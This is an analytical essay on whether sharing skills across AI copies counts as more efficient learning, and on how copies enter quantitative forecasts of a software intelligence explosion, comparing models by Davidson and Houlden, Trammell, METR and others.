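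Both ways of counting give the same answer when a skill has only one user, because dividing by one changes nothing. The defender's best reply is that few skills are entirely local. Macrophages have much in common across labs, and a developer can teach a model what they share once. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, and he calls the ability to share knowledge across copies one of the key advantages of future AI. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company and how much the tasks vary from day to day.

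If T is the cost of the shared training, n is the number of users and L is the cost of learning what is specific to each user, then

cost per user = T/n + L

Suppose it costs $1 million to train a general model of cells and $5,000 to adapt it to one lab's slides. The total cost per lab is $5,100 if 10,000 labs share the model and $5,001 if a million do. Almost all of that is the cost of adapting the model to each lab, which only a better learner can reduce. Widespread sharing therefore makes sample efficiency a larger part of what is left to improve.

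### A new technique with no writing about it

The tax company had two million returns to learn from, but a technique invented last week has no such record. Tom Davidson considers what this would mean for AI research in his 2026 essay for Forethought, and calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

He starts from the point at which a company's AIs could make about as much research progress on their own as its human researchers could without modern AI. These AIs would still be much less sample-efficient than people, and their skill in today's methods would come from human-written explanations, code and practice tasks. If they then invented something as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that material would be much less helpful, and the AIs might fall below human level at using their own inventions.

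Davidson thinks that adding the discoverer's write-up of the technique to the next model's training data would help much less than it seems. Today's models mastered the transformer from tutorials, forum answers and programs that used the idea in many different settings, rather than from the paper that introduced it. A weak learner needs that variety, and a few papers by the discoverer can't provide it, even if they are copied a million times. The discoverer also may not understand the technique very well yet. Davidson remarks that we understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

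Developers can compensate for training's low sample efficiency in several ways. Their AIs could write a large and varied set of examples of a skill, although training on AI-written text alone often works less well than training on a mixture that includes human writing. The developers could also improve the training algorithm or the model's ability to learn from material in its context. All of this takes work, and sticking to familiar techniques to avoid it would also slow progress. Once training is about as sample-efficient as human learning, a write-up of the skill would be enough to share it.

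Davidson doesn't expect the tax to stop progress from accelerating, because each new paradigm would face about the same handicap. If a bottleneck makes every stage take 50% longer, successive stages of four months and one month become six months and one and a half months, so the second is still faster. He would be surprised if the data bottlenecks he expects made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. One reader of the essay was less confident and asked whether such an explosion could start before AI reached roughly human sample efficiency, since good judgment about research has to keep up as the research frontier moves.

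For a new technique, then, having many copies doesn't help much until at least one of them has mastered it. But Carl Shulman offers a good reply for the defender, which Davidson includes in a footnote. People also have to learn new techniques slowly, and nobody can have ten years' experience of something new. An AI could read everything about the technique and practice it across thousands of copies at once. Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, which 10,000 copies could complete in two hours. This comparison overstates how much the copies would learn, because a person's tenth year of practice builds on the first nine, while copies practicing simultaneously can't learn from one another's attempts until those attempts finish. Even so, the AIs could eventually learn new techniques much faster than people, as Shulman expects, without learning more from each attempt.

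### When sharing changes the learner

A middle position treats exact copying as a deployment advantage but counts some other kinds of sharing as improvements in learning itself. Distillation is the clearest candidate, because a student model can learn a skill with far less computation than its teacher needed. This saving occurs even with a single student, so it doesn't depend on spreading the teacher's computation over many copies. Opponents of counting distillation as learning efficiency can answer that the student relies on the teacher's search, and would have to do its own search to learn a skill that no teacher has.

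Pooling is harder to classify because the copies share what they learn while they are still learning. Every large training run works this way, so what counts as one learner is partly a matter of definition. The line between learning and deployment is also less clear for AI that keeps learning while in use. Chollet tests a skill program with learning switched off, but he calls this a conceptual device and notes that in real situations the whole system keeps adapting.

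This is probably the defender's best point. The opponent can still measure such a group by adding up the examples and computation from every contributing copy and counting the resulting skill once. By that standard, a group can learn faster than one copy but less efficiently. Patel expects something like this from AI consultants that learn at work. The first thousand would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing the others had missed.

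The middle position would have stronger support if a model that had received many shared skills needed fewer examples to learn a new one. *Deep Model Fusion* (2023), a survey, reports that averaging several fine-tuned models can produce a better starting point for new tasks than the original model, and can shorten training. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) merged five specialist image models and tested the merged model on three tasks that none of the five had learned, where it beat other merged models by 1.3% to 4.2%. This comparison between merging methods doesn't show that a merged model learns more efficiently than an ordinary one.

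*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) made the more useful comparison, between reusing shared adapters and training a new one. The researchers collected 958 adapters that people had shared online for one 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model and tested them on 62 tasks with 100 examples each. When they adjusted each adapter's strength separately, the best ones improved on the base model by more than 5% on several tasks. But few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples.

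Liu and colleagues found that merging shared adapters with the new one added little, and that adapters chosen at random worked about as well as carefully selected ones. Results were similar even when they replaced the shared adapters with adapters full of random numbers. Random numbers contain no skills, so the small gain probably came from regularization, which stops a model from fitting a few examples too closely. Sharing did help when they trained a set of adapters to be highly relevant to the new tasks. This fits Yadav and colleagues' earlier result, in which merging helped with a new language task only when one of the merged skills was very similar to it. Liu and colleagues used only one base model and small sets of examples, so larger pools of better adapters might still help more.

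Chollet thinks a fair test should account for what a learner already knows about the world, because knowledge can make a task easy without any improvement in learning. But he considers built-in strategies for learning to be part of intelligence. On this view, a model that learns payroll quickly because another model taught it about taxes has more prior knowledge, while one that becomes quicker at learning unrelated skills has become a better learner. Chollet admits that the boundary is partly subjective, since knowledge also makes it easier to acquire skills.

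A convincing experiment would compare three models that differ only in whether and how they acquired a set of earlier skills. One would be the base model without those skills, another would have learned them all from its own training, and the third would have received them by merging or distillation. Researchers would then teach all three a skill unlike any of the others and count the examples and computation each needed. If the base model needed 1,000 examples and the other two needed 400 each, the earlier skills would have made learning easier, and sharing would have passed on that benefit without increasing it. If the third model needed only 200, sharing itself would have produced a better learner.

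## Where copying enters models of an intelligence explosion

A forecast of a software intelligence explosion depends on both how well a single model could learn and how much research the lab's copies could do. Davidson and Houlden keep these almost entirely separate. They give a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They define a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software), which is roughly the recent annual rate from chips and software combined.

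### The list of gains beyond the brain

As a single learner, ASARA would start two to six orders of magnitude behind a person. To estimate how far AI could go beyond that, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning, with a rough guess for each:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training for much longer than a human lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
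| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Building on the differences between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to 7,290 (almost 4 orders of magnitude) and the high ones to 9 × 10¹³ (almost 14). Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Better lessons, for example, would also reduce the time spent on irrelevant material. Adding the gap between ASARA and the brain gives a possible improvement of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

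The largest guess comes from comparing the brain with language models. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections, but at one piece of data per second it takes in only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. The usual rule for language models is 20 tokens per weight, which would make the brain far too large for its data. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained for longer could match a brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains might follow a completely different rule.

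Their discussion of physical constraints mentions "weight sharing", which means using the same weight in several places within one network, not sharing what has been learned between copies. A language model applies the same weights to the first word of a tax return and to the thousandth, so whatever it learns about the word "deductible" works anywhere in the document. A brain has separate physical connections in each place and can't reuse them like this. The model would have this advantage even if nobody copied it. The other constraints on the list, such as slow signals and connections that can adjust only to what is happening nearby, also concern a single learner.

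Of these gains, only coordination concerns what copies can exchange. Instead of using language, AIs might send each other long lists of numbers, and copies might share their activations directly. Davidson and Houlden guess that this could improve what large teams achieve by 3 to 10 times (0.5 to 1 order of magnitude). The other gains would multiply to between 3.4 and 13 orders of magnitude. Coordination also fits awkwardly with them, because a team can work together better without any member learning more efficiently.

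The numbers have little evidence behind them. The list includes no reason for capping the gain from better learning material at 300 times rather than 3,000. On the other hand, Davidson and Houlden point out that the gains would be much larger than any researchers have measured. The best example they cite is a roughly 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

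*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, an earlier research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), estimated a similar total of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude for software. It gave separate estimates for hardware of about 6 orders of magnitude from better chips and 5 from making more chips with energy captured on Earth. If a lab runs more copies because it has bought more chips, those extra copies count toward hardware growth rather than the software total.

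### How the equations count copies

Davidson and Houlden measure software, S, in copies, so S doubles when a lab can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. If an improvement instead makes each AI faster or more capable, they estimate how many extra copies would have been equally useful. They count a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of S, because the lab can use it to train a more capable model that also needs less computation to run. This conversion is speculative. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

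Three equations connect software to research:

L = d × S

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

growth of S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

L is research labor, C is the computing available for experiments, and R combines the two. The letters a, b, c and d are constants. The exponent α measures how much labor matters compared with experiments, and λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

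With C fixed, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα−β). Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which makes the exponent 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.05, an increase of about 3.5%, so progress accelerates only slightly at first.

The ratio r = λα/β summarizes this balance. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

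Copying enters through the equation L = d × S. If better software lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers, research labor doubles. The equation also has no delay, so every improvement reaches the whole workforce at once, an assumption that is much more reasonable for copies than for people.

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of research. In Davidson and Houlden's example, ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking avoids the loss from working in parallel. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times as fast.

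The lab in this example has 900 times as much labor. It would make progress 30 times as fast (900^0.5) if that labor were one researcher thinking 900 times as fast, but only 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3) if it were 900 copies working at normal speed. Extra copies speed up progress less than faster thinking does, but how much less depends on λ, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for λ's value.

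The forecast uses a central speed-up of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers were higher, at 10, 21 and 28. The forecast's figure is lower partly because less capable AIs will probably have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

### Counting the same copies twice

Suppose a forecaster counts sharing a skill as learning more efficiently. For a lab that runs a million human-equivalents, the forecaster divides training compute by a million, which adds 6 orders of magnitude to the room for improvement and raises the range from 6–16 to 12–22. At a tenfold improvement a year, this adds six years of progress to the forecast, although the lab has no better algorithm and no more capable model than before.

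The forecast already includes the million human-equivalents, because they produce the initial speed-up. The equation L = d × S adds the copies that the lab can run as software improves. Including copies in the limit as well counts them twice.

The units also don't match. Davidson and Houlden use orders of magnitude to measure how capable a model could become with the same training compute, and running a million copies of a model doesn't make any of them more capable. They cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A lab with 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed would then have 30 million at 120 times human speed. The extra copies are part of the gain from those six orders of magnitude, so they can't also be a reason to add six more.

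The mistake would change how long progress accelerates as well as where it ends. In the central case, software has 11 orders of magnitude of room and r starts at 1.2. Progress accelerates until r falls below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the limit, after about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the forecaster raises the limit to 17 orders of magnitude, progress accelerates for about 2.8.

The limit also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden begin with 1.7 and subtract about 0.5 for the three orders of magnitude of software progress they expect before ASARA. They assume that r loses a tenth of its value with each order of magnitude because the limit is about ten away. If the limit were 16 orders of magnitude away, the forecaster would subtract only 0.3, so r would start at about 1.4. Progress would then accelerate for 4.7 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8.

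### What a forecaster can add

Sharing could still justify some changes to the forecast, as long as each goes into the right parameter.

Models should represent better coordination mainly as a higher λ. If copies duplicated less of one another's work and λ rose from 0.6 to 0.8, having 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 3.9 instead of 2.8, and ASARA's total speed-up would be 21 instead of 15. With β unchanged, r would rise from 1.2 to 1.6. This change is legitimate because the evidence for r comes from human researchers and therefore reflects how well people coordinate. But a forecaster who makes it should remove coordination from the list of gains beyond the brain, because it already contributes up to one order of magnitude there.

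Coordination might instead improve only once, which would raise the constant b and leave λ unchanged. If switching from people to copies made a team as productive as one ten times its size, progress would be twice as fast (10^0.3), but r would not change.

When discoveries spread faster, the delay between finding an improvement and using it gets shorter. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so with a speed-up of 8 it doubles about every 11 days. If each improvement took another 11 days to reach the AI researchers, and they couldn't start on the next one until it did, progress would be half as fast. The main forecast has no such delay, so it assumes nearly perfect sharing. Any correction to that assumption would therefore slow the forecast progress, for example to account for the long time AIs need to master a technique that nobody has written much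 about.

Davidson and Houlden tested one kind of delay, the time it takes to train a new model. In this version, whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, and the lab uses up one doubling of software to shorten it. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed.

Heavier training is the remaining candidate. Reuse by many copies can justify it, but it adds compute without making the learning algorithm more efficient. It could still affect the comparison with the brain. If half of ASARA's 10²⁸ FLOP went on overtraining so that the model would take less compute to run, excluding that half would reduce the gap with a human learner from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.7. A forecaster could reasonably make this correction, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

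### Copies that make the same mistakes

Hanson suspected in 1994 that a large family of copies would do badly at creative work because its members were too alike. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes the same point about current models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He says the biases of one model's instances are highly correlated, which he calls a severe limitation. Even if every instance were as clever as Einstein, he argues, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

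He gives no measurement of the correlation, but a standard formula shows how much even a weak one would matter. Suppose a lab asks n copies to predict how well a new training method will work and then averages their answers. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average is as accurate as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ = 0.1, ten copies are worth about 5 independent forecasters and a thousand are worth 9.9. A million are still worth slightly less than 10. With ρ = 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than 2.

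This applies to averaging judgments, not to dividing up work. A thousand copies can still write a thousand different programs. Repeated attempts by one model also differ enough to be useful when they can be checked, as with the 32 attempts per math problem in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Correlated errors do the most damage when the answer is hard to check, as when a lab has to choose which large experiment to run. A coordinator can prevent a thousand copies from all testing the same idea, but if the copies share a blind spot, they may all miss the right one.

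Trammell expects teams of AIs to become more varied in how they think, because developers can alter neural networks much more easily than anyone can alter a brain. With fine-tuning and continual learning, a team of AIs could eventually be more varied than a human team of the same size. But very different AIs would be harder to merge, so a lab might have to rely more on distillation and written reports.

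### A ceiling on useful copies

Even if copies make independent errors, adding more might eventually stop helping. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, though, every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. With 10¹⁸ times as much labor, progress would be about 250,000 times as fast (10¹⁸ to the power 0.3). Software that used to double in three months would then double in about 30 seconds, and few useful experiments would finish in that time.

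Trammell argues that standard growth models all share this flaw. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes adding "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever lets a large group divide up its work and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that tests many factory layouts at once and software for managing teams of AI agents. The pace then depends on whichever is scarcer, research labor or this technology.

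The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly than both, automating research might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

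Trammell thinks that switching from people to AI could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because new copies need no education and can share their records directly. Even after that jump, there would still be a limit on how many can usefully work together.

He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data can't show where that ceiling is. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. This would show at what group size extra agents start to repeat work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

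### How other models treat copies

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one. A lab with enough chips to train a leading model could then use those chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years probably many millions. But the first AIs to match human researchers might need to think thousands of times as long as a person to do the same work. Ten million of them would then do only as much as a few thousand experts.

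Their simplest model has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers halve the computing the AI needs, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total never exceeds eight months, so software would improve without limit by then, although real software would reach a physical limit first.

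Every gain in this model comes from running more copies, but that doesn't support counting copies as software progress, because the researchers get those copies by inventing a more efficient AI. Copying the old AI's file would add nothing, since the chips are already full. Davidson and Houlden did a similar check, counting only improvements that let an AI run on less compute, and estimated r at between 1 and 2. Progress could therefore accelerate even if the AIs became more numerous without becoming more capable.

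*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) more explicitly separated an AI's capability from the number of copies that can run. An AI "can readily perform" a task if it is capable enough, but it "can readily automate" the task only if there is enough computing to run copies in place of all the people who do it. The effective compute in the largest training run determines what AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to perform a fifth of them. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, effective compute also contributes to production and research alongside human labor, and the largest training run is modeled separately. A more efficient algorithm helps with training as well as with production and research, but copying helps only with production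 and research.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the team behind *AI 2027*, describes Epoch AI's GATE as a similar model. GATE combines the share of research tasks that AI can do with the computing available to run AI workers and experiments. The team's own model gives most weight to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. More automated coding helps at first, but then the lab runs short of computing for experiments. The fastest scenarios usually require taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Taste comes from training, so adding copies of an AI researcher with poor taste wouldn't do much to start an intelligence explosion.

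The number of copies has no effect in a deliberately simple model from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so quickly that the task never holds up research, so running more copies of the same AI doesn't help. If AI can do 99% of the work, people can put 100 times as much effort into the remaining 1%. Near the middle of METR's assumptions, the exponent on labor is about 0.2, so this hundredfold gain in labor makes research only 100^0.2, or about 2.5, times as fast.

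METR also assumes that training and running AI become more efficient at the same rate. This simplifies the model but means it can't represent a lab that uses more compute in training so that each copy needs less to run.

These differences matter a great deal if a lab finds a way to run 1,000 times as many copies of the same AI on the same chips:

| Model | Effect on research |
|---|---|
| Forethought's simplest model | 1,000 times as fast |
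| Davidson and Houlden | About 8 times as fast |
| Trammell | Faster, up to a ceiling |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Faster coding, until computing for experiments runs short |
| Davidson's 2023 model | More of the tasks that the AI can already do become automated |
| METR | No change |

None of these effects improves how well the AI learns in any of the models, but the models' estimates of the copies' value differ enormously.

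### Doubts about the data

Even a model that puts copying in the right place needs a measure of how quickly software has improved, and the measurements are poor. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Including margins of error, the estimates range from 1.1 to 300. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

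Because r compares the growth of software with the growth of research effort, a different rate of software improvement would change it. Several earlier estimates used a threefold improvement a year. Using tenfold instead would roughly double r, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3, and would make an explosion look much more likely.

But some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than research. In experiments discussed in an Epoch AI essay, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If this is right, a single invention kept producing larger gains as labs bought more chips. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on that, so estimates of r would be too high. The evidence is weak because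 it extends small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. The essay treats it as a reason to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, though still possible.

Distillation can also make software progress look faster than it is, because analysts usually count only the computing used to train the student model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing to train, so analysts would record an efficiency gain of more than 30 times.

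Epoch AI suspects that distillation matters less for the most advanced models, and some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. But even a small effect could matter when r is close to 1. Suppose researchers measure a tenfold yearly improvement and calculate an r of 1.4. If distillation accounts for a factor of two, the improvement without it is fivefold. Since ln 5 is about 70% of ln 10, r falls to 0.98, just below the level at which progress would accelerate.
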